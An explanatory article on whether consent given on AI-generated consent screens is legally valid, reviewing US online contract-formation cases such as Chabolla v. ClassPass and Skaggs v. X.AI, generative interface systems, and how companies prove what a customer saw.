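# Is user consent valid when an AI composes the consent screen?

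## What is being consented to, and how an AI comes to write the screen

A consent screen is any screen, dialog or chat message that asks a person to agree to terms, a charge, a use of data or an action. For most of the web's history, a designer drew the screen in advance, a lawyer could read it, and thousands of customers saw the same one. An AI model can now write the words and arrange the buttons for one person at the moment of use. The question is whether a court or regulator will uphold the consent of somebody who clicks "Agree" or "Confirm" on such a generated screen.

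Whether consent is legally valid depends on what the button said, what else the user could see, and which permissions the click covered. A record of the click alone does not show these facts. The main tests for consent in the United States and the European Union do not depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the screen. But few courts have ruled on a screen generated for a single user, so much of the answer has to be inferred from cases about fixed screens.

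### One click, four consents

A gym's app might compose a screen with a single button, "Start my free month". A customer who presses it accepts the linked terms of use, starts a subscription at $30 a month once the free month ends, lets the gym use her location to suggest classes, and lets the app's booking software reserve places for her.

| What the click gives | On the gym's screen | What the law asks |
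|---|---|---|
| Assent to a contract | The linked terms of use | Reasonable notice of the terms, and an act that a reasonable person would read as agreement |
| Consent to a charge | $30 a month after the free month | For online subscriptions that renew by default, US federal law requires clear disclosure of the material terms and the customer's express informed consent before the charge |
| Consent to the use of personal data | Her location | Where a business relies on consent, EU law requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous choice, which the person can later withdraw |
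| Permission for software to act | The class bookings | No single statute sets the test; the nearest body of law, agency, looks to what the user's words and conduct reasonably authorised |

US law calls the gym's offer a negative option, meaning that the seller treats silence or failure to cancel as agreement to further charges.

One click can be valid consent for one of these purposes and not for another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Automated User Interfaces, and the New Laws*, a 2023 note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists practices that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, objects to. One of them is placing material terms in a general terms document or behind a hyperlink. In contract law a hyperlink is often enough, so the terms of use might bind the gym's customer to a clause she never opened, while the gym still lacks valid consent to the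 $30. Consent for the location data could be invalid for another reason. Colorado's privacy rules, as ArentFox Schiff describes them, require a business to give "accept" and "refuse" equal prominence, and the gym's screen has no way to refuse.

Some companies already ask for these things one at a time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a person who signs in to another company's product with a ChatGPT account shares their name, email address and profile picture, and approves any further access separately. The user must also opt in separately before an outside app can spend credits they have bought.

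### What counts as agreement

American courts follow the objective theory of contract, under which a person's intention is whatever a reasonable person on the other side of the deal would take her outward acts to mean, regardless of what she privately thought. A Georgia appeals court stated this rule in *Thornton v. Uber Technologies*, a dispute over whether Ryan Thornton had accepted Uber's terms.

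Terms can therefore bind people who never read them. A tenant who signs a lease unread has agreed to it, because the landlord may take the signature at face value, and a click can work the same way. Lawyers call the outward act assent. But nobody can reasonably take a click to mean "I accept those terms" if the person clicking had no fair chance to notice that there were any. In Thornton's case, the phone's on-screen keyboard may have covered the notice, and the appeals court found that the trial judge had erred in treating Thornton's assent as settled while that was in doubt. Assent depended on what that phone showed at that moment. A company with a fixed design can at least start from the design file and work out what a given phone would have shown, but a generated screen may have no design file.

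The objective test takes the standpoint of the other party, here the seller whose software composed the screen. A seller who told a model to maximise acceptances has reason to doubt that a click shows understanding. Engineered assent is agreement that a business obtains by designing or optimising the screen to produce acceptance rather than understanding. Arguably, a reasonable seller could not treat a click obtained this way as agreement to terms that the screen played down. That is an inference from the general rule, and a court might well prefer to ask only whether the notice was visible.

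Courts also classify online agreements by what the user must do to accept them. In a clickwrap, the user must expressly accept the terms, usually by ticking a box or clicking "I agree". One example is a ride-hailing app that blocks further use until the customer ticks "I agree" and presses "Confirm". A sign-in wrap states that signing up, continuing or buying also means accepting linked terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), the federal appeals court found that a fitness-class website most closely resembled a sign-in wrap because it linked to its terms but let customers buy a subscription without reading them. A browsewrap requires no act beyond using the site. For example, a shop may put a "Terms" link in its footer that leads to terms stating that every visitor accepts them.

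These labels are unsettled. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a law review note on California cases, lists a fourth type, scrollwrap, in which the user has to scroll through the terms before accepting, and questions whether the categories will stay useful. In *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), the internet law scholar Goldman points out that the court in the ClassPass case changed its own earlier definitions, and he calls the whole taxonomy "trash". Generated screens give critics another argument, because the labels describe individual screens. A model that composes each checkout afresh can put a tick-box on one and a line of small print on the next, which leaves the business with no single type of agreement with its customers.

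### How a model makes a screen

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research, is the fullest public account of the process. It describes a system that answers a user's request with a complete web page, and includes the instructions that an early prototype used.

The process starts with a standing instruction that the developers write once and the model receives every time. The prototype's instruction ran to about 3,000 words of principles, examples, planning steps and technical rules. Two of those rules would matter if the same instruction governed a consent screen. One is to avoid long stretches of text and use visual or interactive features instead, which is sensible for a page about fractals but dangerous for renewal terms. The other is to remove any element that has no working function behind it, so the model would remove a "No thanks" link that the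 engineers had not yet connected.

The prototype next received the particulars of the case: the user's request, the conversation so far, the date and, if the user shared it, a location. A seller could add the user's purchase history and a business goal, such as raising the share of visitors who subscribe. In 2023, ArentFox Schiff was already writing about companies rushing to tailor their interfaces to individual users with generative AI. A business can state its goal in the instruction, or introduce it less visibly by keeping the versions of a screen that get the most clicks and discarding the others.

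Designs differ in what the model then produces. In Google's research system, the model writes a whole page of HTML code. Alternatively, the model can pick parts from a catalogue that the application's developers have approved. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) presented an open format for this, in which the model sends a description of the screen and no executable code. In the A2UI documentation's worked example, a restaurant booking, the model sends a heading ("Book Your Table"), a date picker and a button. The button is labelled "Confirm", and pressing it sends back an action named "confirm_booking". The model supplies the label and the action separately, and nothing in the example forces them to match, so a faulty or badly instructed model could put the label "See available times" on a button that sends the booking.

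Finally, software displays the output. In Google's prototype, small programs first repaired the page. Leviathan and colleagues list nine, all for technical tasks such as inserting keys for map services or fixing styling errors. The instruction requires the model to verify facts by search, but none of the nine programs checks that it did. The browser then displays the page as it stands. With A2UI, the application on the user's device draws the parts in its own style. The model chooses the words and the application's developers control the type size and colour, so whether a notice of terms is conspicuous may depend on two companies.

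A model may write none, some or all of a consent screen. In a fixed template, people wrote the words and layout beforehand, and a conventional program at most fills in the price from the billing system. This is an ordinary screen, even if an AI chooses when to show it. In a template with generated wording, the layout is fixed but the model writes some of the text, such as a sentence telling a particular customer what the upgrade would do for her. In a fully generated screen, the model produces both the words and the layout. The amount of generated text is a poor guide to the risk. A model that writes a whole page around a price taken from the billing system may do less damage than one that writes a single sentence about renewal. The facts to watch are the operative terms: the parties, the price, the renewal, the data use, the action the software will take and how to undo it.

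Li, Jiang and Selvaraj (2025), in *Portal UX Agent*, argue for a middle course between free-form code and static screens. They write that free-form code allows the most variety but often hurts reliability and security, while static screens are easy to govern but cannot adapt. In their system, built at Microsoft, the model only plans the screen, and a conventional program assembles it from vetted components and layouts. This makes the result easier to audit, but it does not by itself vet the wording, so an approved text box can still contain a false sentence. The security that Google advertises for A2UI has the same limit, since it protects against harmful code.

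Once a model writes any of the text, nobody can read every screen before release. *GUIDE* (Wu, 2026) presents a tool for designers, who can neither specify nor see every interface such a system may produce. They inspect and correct examples, and the system adapts from these. Twelve design practitioners who tried it preferred the adapted screens to those from a strong baseline. The law firm ArentFox Schiff similarly advises companies to have people check representative samples at regular intervals and watch complaints. Sampling gives a business a useful error rate, but that rate is of limited help in a dispute over what one customer saw.

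### What raters thought of generated pages

The Google study measured whether people like these pages, not whether they understand them. Leviathan and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and discarded eight. Their system built a page for each of the other 92, and so did freelance web designers, who charged $100 to $130 a page and took three to five hours on average. In paired comparisons, raters preferred the generated page to ordinary formatted chatbot text 82.8% of the time and to the top Google search result 90% of the time. When the generated page was paired with a designer's, raters chose the designer's page half the time and the generated one 35.3% of the time, and had no preference in the remainder.

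Gemini 3, the newest model the team tried, produced no output errors on these prompts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 29% of them. Generation was still slow, often taking a minute or two per page, but raters saw only finished pages, so the comparison didn't account for the delay.

These numbers are thin evidence about consent, though they are encouraging for a business that wants attractive screens. The researchers also ran a second set of 100 prompts, which they print in full, for things like a history of tea, a comparison of air fryers or a plan for a trip to Japan. None involves the user accepting terms, paying or handing over data. The raters stated only which page they preferred. Nobody asked them what they had learned from it, even though a person can easily prefer a page that misled her.

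Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, come somewhat closer. They had 14 models build interfaces from 500 instructions, including sign-in forms and shop pages, and scored the 7,000 screenshots from 1 to 5 on understanding, trust, usability, control and transparency. Every model scored between 4.5 and 4.9 on understanding, but none reached 3 on transparency. Forms, the category nearest to a consent screen, had the highest overall score of the six categories for every model. The scores for each model come from a panel of simulated judges, not people, though the panel's overall scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.92). They are also based on still images, not on people using the interfaces. If the pattern carries over to consent screens, users may agree confidently because a screen seems easy to follow, even though it discloses little.

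### Whose AI wrote it

Google introduced an interface of this kind with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*). *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) announced in August that Google's generative interfaces were live worldwide in English in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and had begun to appear in the AI summaries above ordinary results. On 7 October, OpenAI released a ChatGPT feature called Intelligent UI to most paying plans, and to free users from the next day. Wheatley reports that it can produce buttons, forms and charts from a library of components.

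Google's examples are study aids, and OpenAI's are calculators, bill splitters and games. Neither company presented the feature as a way to collect agreement or payment. Business software comes closer to that use. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), last updated in June 2026, describes a format open to any developer. When Google launched the format, a product manager for Gemini Enterprise, Google's system for company AI agents, expected customers to generate anything from data entry forms to approval dashboards.

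The rules depend on whose AI writes the consent screen. If it is the seller's AI, the party writing the screen is also the party that wants the user to agree. The seller is then the deployer, the business that puts the AI system in front of users, and contract law and consumer protection law apply directly to it.

A platform's AI can act as an intermediary between a customer and a business. In one of Google's published demonstrations, a user uploads a photo, a remote AI agent composes a form for a landscaping customer, and the host application displays it. Such an agent may run on another organisation's servers. If the form ended in an order button, the landscaper who gains from the click, the company whose model wrote the text and the company whose application displayed it could be three separate firms, and it would be unclear whose statement the screen was.

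Some consent requests come from the user's own assistant, an AI system that shops, browses or runs commands for her, rather than from a seller. The assistant sends an approval request before it acts, and her answer is an instruction to her own software. The seller may never see that screen. Rules about the notice a seller must give fit this case badly, and the scope of her permission matters more. The "dots" that OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026 are assistants of this sort, always-on agents that a user connects to her apps, gives a goal and tells what they may do without asking. On the same day, OpenAI began to let plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, show their own forms beside the conversation. A ChatGPT user can therefore see an outside company's form, an interface generated by OpenAI's model and a request from her own assistant in the same application, and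 could easily mistake one for another.

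## Testing whether the user agreed to the terms under US contract law

Disputes over online terms usually reach court when a customer sues and the company responds that its terms require her to sue in a particular state or go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. She replies that she never agreed to any terms. The judge must then decide whether a contract exists, usually by studying screenshots. State law governs that question even in federal court, and the company has to prove that the customer agreed.

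The leading rulings all concern fixed screens. They matter for AI-generated screens because judges have decided cases on very small differences in wording and layout, and a generator can produce thousands of such differences.

### Notice, then an act

If a customer did not actually know of the terms, courts find that she agreed to them only if the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she then did something, such as pressing a button, that unambiguously showed her acceptance. The test is based on the assumption that a person pressed the button, so a click by an AI assistant raises separate questions.

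Courts developed the test over twenty years. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users had pressed a button to download free software. The page mentioned licence terms only further down, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that this was not enough to alert them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller had put a "Terms of Use" link close to its checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that the terms did not bind customers because the bookseller had not told them that making a purchase meant agreeing to those terms.

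In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the Second Circuit found that the user had agreed to Uber's terms. The payment screen was uncluttered, the link to the terms was blue and underlined, and there was a warning that creating an account meant agreeing to them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a tiny grey notice, "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", on a page with a button labelled "This is correct, Continue!" The court suggested wording that would have worked: "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions."

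The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that the states have enacted with variations, also defines "conspicuous". A term is conspicuous if it is written, displayed or presented so that a reasonable person whom it would bind "ought to have noticed it". The judge, not the jury, decides whether a term meets this test. The long-standing text gives examples, such as a heading in capitals or type that differs from the surrounding text in size, font or colour. A 2022 revision, which each state must adopt for itself, drops the examples and directs courts to consider the totality of the circumstances. The Code uses the word for matters such as warranty disclaimers in a sale of goods. The online cases mostly rest on general contract law instead, but their standard is close to the Code's, since it depends on whether a court can fairly assume that a reasonably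 prudent internet user would have seen the notice.

### ClassPass, screen by screen

The Ninth Circuit has examined a sign-up process most closely in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc*. In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a month of fitness classes for $39, with a subscription that renewed at $79. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed about a year later. When she sued, ClassPass invoked the arbitration clause in its terms. To buy the subscription, she had gone through a landing page and three more screens.

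| Screen | Notice of terms | Where it stood | Button | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | None | – | "Continue" | No sign that further terms existed |
| Screen 1 | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree to" the linked terms | Below both buttons, in the smallest type on the page | "Continue", with the Facebook option underneath | Not conspicuous: somebody using her email address had no reason to read past the Facebook option |
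| Screen 2 | "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use" | Between the name fields and the button | "Continue" | No button was labelled "sign up", so it was unclear which act meant agreement |
| Screen 3 | "I agree to the Terms of Use" | Above the button, below a question about gift cards | "Redeem now" | Nothing connected the button with the terms, and "redeem" could have referred to a gift card |

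ClassPass worded the notice on screen 1 correctly but put it where the court thought few people would look. The notices on screens 2 and 3 were better placed but wrongly worded. The judges would not let the company combine the good parts, because a click on one screen cannot accept a notice that appears only on the next. "Three faulty notices do not equal a proper one," they wrote. They did not decide whether screens 2 and 3 were conspicuous enough, since both failed anyway because they lacked a clear act of agreement.

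The judges also asked whether the nature of the deal should have led Chabolla to expect terms. The words "plan" and "membership" suggested a lasting relationship, while "no commitments" and "cancel anytime" suggested the opposite. The court treated this evidence as evenly balanced, so it did not help the party with the burden of proof.

Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He pointed out that Screen 1 had only 107 words, 18 of which were the notice. In his view, an internet user of the 2020s has seen "Terms of Use" links everywhere and would not have missed three in a row, and someone who had just typed in her card number would know what "Redeem now" meant. He warned that under the majority's approach "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". Crowell & Moring's *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* reports that ClassPass asked the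 full court to rehear the case and argued that the law had never required "magic words". The Ninth Circuit was still applying the decision in August 2026.

### How exact the words must be

The Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) seven weeks after the ClassPass ruling. JustAnswer charged people $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, then enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. It had redesigned its payment page several times, so the court had to consider the customers separately. One saw a grey notice that blended into a grey background. Another saw a notice in a readable colour, but the text was still small and not next to the button. The court held that neither notice was conspicuous enough.

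The other three customers saw a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, a sentence beginning "I agree", and a button labelled "Connect now". The court found the sentence inadequate because it did not explain that pressing "Connect now" meant agreeing to the terms, and it did not consider whether the customers would have noticed the sentence. It added that the result might have been different if the customers had needed to tick the box themselves, because that would have been a clickwrap agreement, which is presumptively enforceable. The Ninth Circuit in *Godun* also held that the type of deal matters only to the first question, whether users would notice the terms. An obvious subscription may lead users to look harder for terms, but the notice must still tell them that clicking the button means agreeing.

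Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that opinion and then a second one criticising the precedent he had just applied. He argued that under the ordinary objective test, nobody has to tell someone signing a paper contract that a signature counts as agreement. He accepted that the Ninth Circuit's rule has the benefit of a bright line, but thought it came very close to requiring magic words. He asked his court to revisit the rule, or at least confine it to California law, and said that the Second Circuit had got the question right.

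In *Edmundson v. Klarna Inc* (2023), Najah Edmundson had paid for a purchase through Klarna, which splits a price into four instalments. Klarna's last screen showed the payment plan, followed by the sentence "I agree to the payment terms" and a button labelled "Confirm and continue". The trial judge found nothing on the screen to tell users that clicking the button meant agreeing to a contract. The Second Circuit reversed. Proskauer's *That's a Wrap* explains the court's reasoning that a reasonable user would understand that clicking the button confirmed her agreement. She also could not have believed that those few lines were all the terms of the service, so she was responsible for finding the rest.

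Klarna's screen and ClassPass's screen 3 both have a bare "I agree" followed by a button that does not mention agreeing, but only Klarna's bound the customer. "Confirm" is a better word for accepting something than "Redeem", and Klarna had no gift-card question in the way, but its screen would very probably have failed under the Ninth Circuit's rule too. Both courts believe that the states' laws on the point are much the same, so they disagree about how to apply the same principle.

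New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, is relatively lenient. In *Wu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), it applied what it called "centuries-old principles" to an update of Uber's terms. The customer had already sued Uber over an injury when she received the update, and she argued that the company therefore knew she did not want arbitration. The court held that she had still agreed to the updated terms, according to Carlton Fields' *New York Court of Appeals Upholds Web-Based Clickwrap Agreement*.

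The leniency has limits. In *Sudakow v. CleanChoice Energy, Inc.*, the Second Circuit refused to hold an electricity customer to arbitration terms that the company had sent her about three weeks after she signed up. Kessler warns in *Four Recent Second Circuit Decisions Make Arbitration Just Another Contract* that companies should not expect a cluttered screen to pass in that circuit either.

Pennsylvania's intermediate appeals court asks for more than either circuit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pennsylvania Courts Raise the Bar for Clickwrap Arbitration Clauses* (2026), the court now holds that the registration or purchase screen itself should tell consumers that they give up a jury trial by agreeing, and that the linked terms should put the waiver where people will see it. In one case, the company provided a checkbox with the terms linked immediately below it, but lost because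 the arbitration clause was in small type on pages 7 and 8 of a ten-page document. The state's supreme court had vacated the decision that introduced this approach, but the appeals court adopted it again in 2026, as Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns* (2026) recounts.

A tick-box is the safest choice in most of the country, but it does not make every clause enforceable. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and nearby states, refused to enforce an arbitration clause against tenants who had ticked a box before paying rent online. The payment service had reserved the right to change the clause at any time without telling them, so its own promise to arbitrate did not bind it.

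### Typing into a chat

The most detailed ruling of 2026 was *Skaggs v. X.AI*. Austin Skaggs accused xAI of passing his conversations with its chatbot, Grok, to third parties. xAI wanted to move the case to Texas under its terms, arguing that he had accepted them on two screens. On 13 August, a federal judge in San Jose ruled against the company, rejecting both screens as evidence that he had agreed.

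The trade site PPC Land describes the sign-up page from the judge's order. On a black background, under the heading "Create your account", were four buttons for signing up by X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was the line "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, and at the bottom a grey line reading "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". The links were underlined, but white beside light grey text. xAI called the notice "a prominent banner" directly beneath every button. The judge answered that a new user picks one button and loses interest in the rest, and that even someone who picked the lowest button would stop reading at the "Sign in" line, because it concerns people who already have an account.

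The second screen was the chat itself. xAI argued that Skaggs accepted the terms again whenever he sent Grok a query, because the page said "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this a browsewrap, but the judge classed it as a sign-in wrap because visitors who sent no message did not agree to the terms. Sending a message could therefore count as acceptance in principle. xAI lost because the text box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between to draw the user's eye down. The links in the notice were also not underlined.

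Skaggs had opened an account he did not need and used it repeatedly to discuss his health and finances, and the judge thought such a user should expect terms. The context therefore helped xAI, but it could not make up for the layout of the screens. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, by Goldman, is more sympathetic to the company about context. Goldman would expect heavy Grok users to be on their guard, but he agrees that the screens were clearly deficient after the ClassPass ruling and that xAI could easily have avoided the defects.

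A chat message is weaker evidence of agreement than a click on "I agree", because people send messages for some other purpose, such as getting an answer about a pension. JustAnswer had tried to get agreement through its chat, with a line under the chat box stating that a disclaimer covered the conversation. In *Godun*, the Ninth Circuit gave that line no weight because the terms of service were two links away and the line appeared only after the customer had signed up.

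Neither case involved a chatbot that asks for agreement in its own words, so applying them to one extends their reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "Shall I set you up on the monthly plan? Our usual terms apply", and the user types "sounds good". She has fairly clearly accepted the plan, but it is less clear that she has accepted the terms. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the message would have had to include a link she could recognise and state that replying "yes" meant agreeing to the terms.

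On 22 October the same federal district court decided *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, about subscriptions to Grok. Rose had joined through the second of the four buttons, "Sign up with email", and the court found the notice inadequate for the same reason as in Skaggs's case. In a footnote, the court distinguished an earlier ruling by screen size, reasoning that a computer user has a larger area to search and is less likely than a phone user to find a line at the edge. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026) notes a further flaw, which the court did not expressly address. The notice referred to "continuing", but the button labels began "Sign up with".

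### Wins that are hard to square with the losses

ClassPass won a later case, *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, decided on 9 April 2026. The customer complained about credits she could not redeem. She had seen a sign-up screen and a checkout screen in 2019, and another checkout screen when she rejoined in 2023. Judge William Orrick held that she had agreed to the terms, including arbitration. The sign-up notice was below the "Continue with Facebook" button, but its links were bold, underlined and blue, and the page had the heading "Sign up", which Chabolla's screens had lacked.

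In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, Goldman finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the earlier one against ClassPass. The notice on the sign-up screen referred to "sign up with Facebook", but the button was labelled "Continue with Facebook". ClassPass had lost before over this kind of mismatch. The 2023 notice referred to "the" button when there were two, and the judge read "the" to mean "either" and did not cite the JustAnswer ruling. Goldman also complains that judges keep announcing what consumers expect without any evidence.

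He attributes the different results to tiny variations, which seems right for the sign-up screen but not for the 2019 checkout screen. The notice on that checkout screen began with "By clicking the Redeem now button", followed by the words of agreement. Chabolla's screen 3 had a button with the same label, but its notice lacked the opening clause, which is what the Ninth Circuit had asked for. ClassPass seems to have shown these two versions of its checkout within about a year of each other.

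In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a court in New York ruled on 15 October that a man whose account X had terminated had to litigate in Texas. When he joined, X had put a blue, underlined link near the "Create My Account" button and had noted that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. In October 2024 he pressed "Got it" on a pop-up announcing new terms, and the court held that X had reasonably communicated those terms to him. Goldman doubts that pressing "Got it" accepts the terms, since nothing in the pop-up told users that it would. Chen represented himself and did not dispute the link or the click, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would decide a contested case. A California court following *Godun* would probably look for a sentence explaining what pressing the button meant. According to the broadcaster KQED, X's sister company xAI argues in another case that three users accepted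 its terms by pressing "Got it" twice each, and their lawyers deny that it has shown any agreement.

### A checklist, applied to a generator

The Ninth Circuit said in *Godun* that it had "not created a checklist for website designers". The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, likewise made no single design element mandatory in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026). Still, judges repeatedly consider the same six features. The cases involved fixed screens, so any conclusion about a generator that varies these features from user to user is an inference.

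1. **Size.** Judges compare the notice with the text around it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an unpublished ruling about a seller of home alarms, the words "Place order" looked about twice as large as the notice. A generator can therefore spoil a notice without touching it. If the model enlarges the price and the headline for a customer who likes bargains, the same line of terms becomes the smallest thing on her page.

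2. **Contrast.** A link should look different from the page behind it and also from the words beside it. Grok's white links passed the first comparison and failed the second. A generator that adapts its colours to a user's dark theme could turn a standard blue link into a pale one for her alone. With a format like A2UI, this risk lies mostly with the application's developers.

3. **Distance from the button.** Zeus, a video service, put its link in small grey type beneath two large red subscription buttons, and two of the three judges in the Eleventh Circuit held that users would not read past the buttons. The third thought that directly beneath the buttons was exactly where a user would look. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, accepted a notice just below a "Calculate" button, though it called the question close. Directly above the button is safer.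 The risk with a generator is that it inserts something in the gap, say a testimonial or a discount reminder, for some users and not for others.

4. **Clutter.** SimpliSafe's order page also had a warning that the site would save the customer's card details, in larger italic type and navy blue. The Ninth Circuit counted that against the company, since it had evidently known how to make a notice stand out and had not done so for its terms. A model that adds a helpful, well-designed tip to one customer's checkout could have the same effect. Google's prototype instruction, with its preference for visual features over long text, would encourage exactly this.

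5. **Expectation of a continuing relationship.** Registration and subscriptions suggest that terms exist, and a one-off purchase does so much less. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* describes a clothing retailer that lost in 2025 although its link was close to the "Place Order" button, because the customer had used guest checkout. A generator can change this impression with a few words. If it writes "no commitment" for visitors who hesitate, the seller has its weakest case against the customers who were least sure they wanted the deal.

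6. **Match between notice and button.** The notice should name the act that counts as agreement, and the button should carry the same words. SimpliSafe's form had the phrase "By submitting this number" and a button labelled "Next". The Ninth Circuit thought a user might reasonably believe that she submitted nothing until the whole process was over. A dress retailer's notice was conspicuous enough for a California judge in Kilpatrick's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2025), but no prompt tied the click to the terms, and it failed. So did a clinic whose button was labelled "Get more info", in National Law Review's *Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026).

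The match between the button label and the notice is the item that AI generation is most likely to disrupt. Button labels are short and easy to vary, and a business that tests them for clicks will vary them. The notice is legal text that people tend to leave alone. A system that rewrites the label but keeps the notice fixed will routinely produce mismatches, at least in the Ninth Circuit's sense. A box that the user must tick herself removes most of these problems, provided the model cannot pre-tick it or leave it out.

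### Two users, two results

Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, in which a federal court in Pennsylvania reached opposite results for users of the same financial app because they had seen different screens. All three customers had pressed "Continue" on a 2019 screen that linked to the terms but didn't explain what would count as accepting them, and the judge found that this bound none of them. Two of them later saw a 2025 screen which stated that pressing "I agree" meant accepting the terms, including arbitration. The judge put those two customers' claims on hold for arbitration and let the third customer's claims go ahead in court. Cleo has appealed the part it lost.

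The SimpliSafe case divided in the same way. The order page and the first two forms for a trial of the alarm service did not bind either customer. SimpliSafe had shown a further form to only one of them, Travis Schlueter-Beckner, and both sides accepted that it created an arbitration agreement. His claims therefore went to an arbitrator, while those of his fellow plaintiff, Zach Babka, did not. One person can also see screens that differ in how well they establish agreement. Proskauer explains that the customer in *Dahdah* had visited the mortgage site three times, and that the court relied on the first and third visits because the page had a different format on the second.

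In the *Hoover* and SimpliSafe cases, people had designed the screen in only a few versions. A generator could create the same division between two customers who sign up in the same minute. Suppose the gym's app shows both of them the line "By pressing Start my free month, you agree to the Terms of Use" directly above the button. The first customer's button is labelled "Start my free month". The second has hesitated, so the model gives her a gentler label, "See if it suits me". Under *Chabolla* and *Godun*, the gym could probably hold the first customer to its terms and probably not the second. A judge following *Edmundson* might bind them both if the rest of the screen made clear that pressing the button started a membership. No court has decided such a case, and the result would also depend on whether anyone could prove which label each customer saw.

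When a company shows everyone the same page, a ruling about one customer is a good guide to the rest, and the company can correct the page for everyone at once. If the wording varies by user, whether each customer agreed becomes a separate question. The company might have to defend thousands of screens one at a time, and customers could find it harder to sue as a group, because a class action requires that their claims have enough in common.

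## Proving what the screen said, and what follows if it misdescribed the deal

A company that wants to hold a customer to its terms must show that the customer more likely than not agreed to them, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Normally that means showing the judge the screen that this particular customer saw. In *Newton v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, applying Georgia law, asked for evidence of the terms and of how the screen displayed them, from a witness with personal knowledge of both. The court cited an earlier case that the company lost, *Bazemore v. Jefferson Capital Systems*. The company's witness in that case swore that the customer had accepted the terms on a certain date but did not explain how he knew, and the company produced neither the terms nor the screen.

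### Screenshots of the wrong screen

Eventbrite, a ticket seller, had screenshots but still failed to move a lawsuit to arbitration. Customers had sued it for refunds after the pandemic stopped their events. In *Snow v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2020), Judge Orrick, who would later rule for ClassPass, refused Eventbrite's request for arbitration. He had six screens to assess separately, because the company's desktop site, mobile site and app each had their own sign-up and purchase pages. Most of the images dated from January 2016 or from the time of the lawsuit, but the customers had signed up from January 2018 onwards and bought their tickets from December 2019. Eventbrite swore that the pages had changed only "slightly". The judge replied that small differences in design had decided earlier cases. Eventbrite also offered one image as the screen a customer saw in August 2019, but it included a "Continue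 with Apple" button that, according to the company's own evidence, was not introduced until April 2020.

PayPal had similar trouble in February 2026 over Honey, its browser extension for finding discount codes. In *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised*, Goldman reviews PayPal's evidence about twelve named customers, much of which came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The 2019 capture showed how people signed up with an email address, which apparently none of the customers had done. The 2021 and 2022 captures were incomplete and showed no mention of terms. The 2020 capture showed a tick-box beside the terms, but a still image could not prove that users had to tick it, and another box on the page, for marketing emails, was probably optional. The judge accepted the captures from 2016 to 2018 as evidence, but they showed small, faint text that referred to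 "TOS", and he doubted that users at the time knew the abbreviation. PayPal won against only two customers, who had joined in 2023 or 2024. Goldman thinks a video of the page in use would have settled whether users had to tick the box.

### Proof that worked

Eventbrite tried again, and in *Snow v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2021) the same judge, Orrick, sent the customers to arbitration. This time the company's director of engineering swore to how the purchase page had looked at the relevant time and explained why. The testimony covered 13 of Sherri Snow's 14 orders, and Eventbrite admitted that it did not know what the screen for the other had looked like. Orrick stated his displeasure that the company now disowned images it had vouched for the first time.

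Experian, a credit bureau, has relied in several cases on declarations from one employee, Dan Smith, who directs product operations for its consumer services. They describe the sign-up form, the date the customer enrolled and the terms in force that day, with copies attached. The trial judge in *Newton* rejected one because Smith described what a consumer would see and not what Laura Newton saw, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed. In *Simensky v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), a non-precedential ruling, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reached the same result for a customer who had never denied opening the account. Smith had learned the facts through his job and the company's records, and the court did not require him to have seen the customer enrol. In *Frishkorn v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2026), a federal court in western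 Pennsylvania accepted his account of an enrolment almost ten years earlier, in July 2016. The customer swore only that he was unaware he had signed up and did not recall any arbitration agreement.

Proving what the screen said does not settle whether it was good enough. In *Sanchez v. Maggy London International Ltd* (2025), a dress retailer showed the court its checkout page as it looked on the day of the order, but lost because the page did not tell customers that clicking meant agreeing to the terms.

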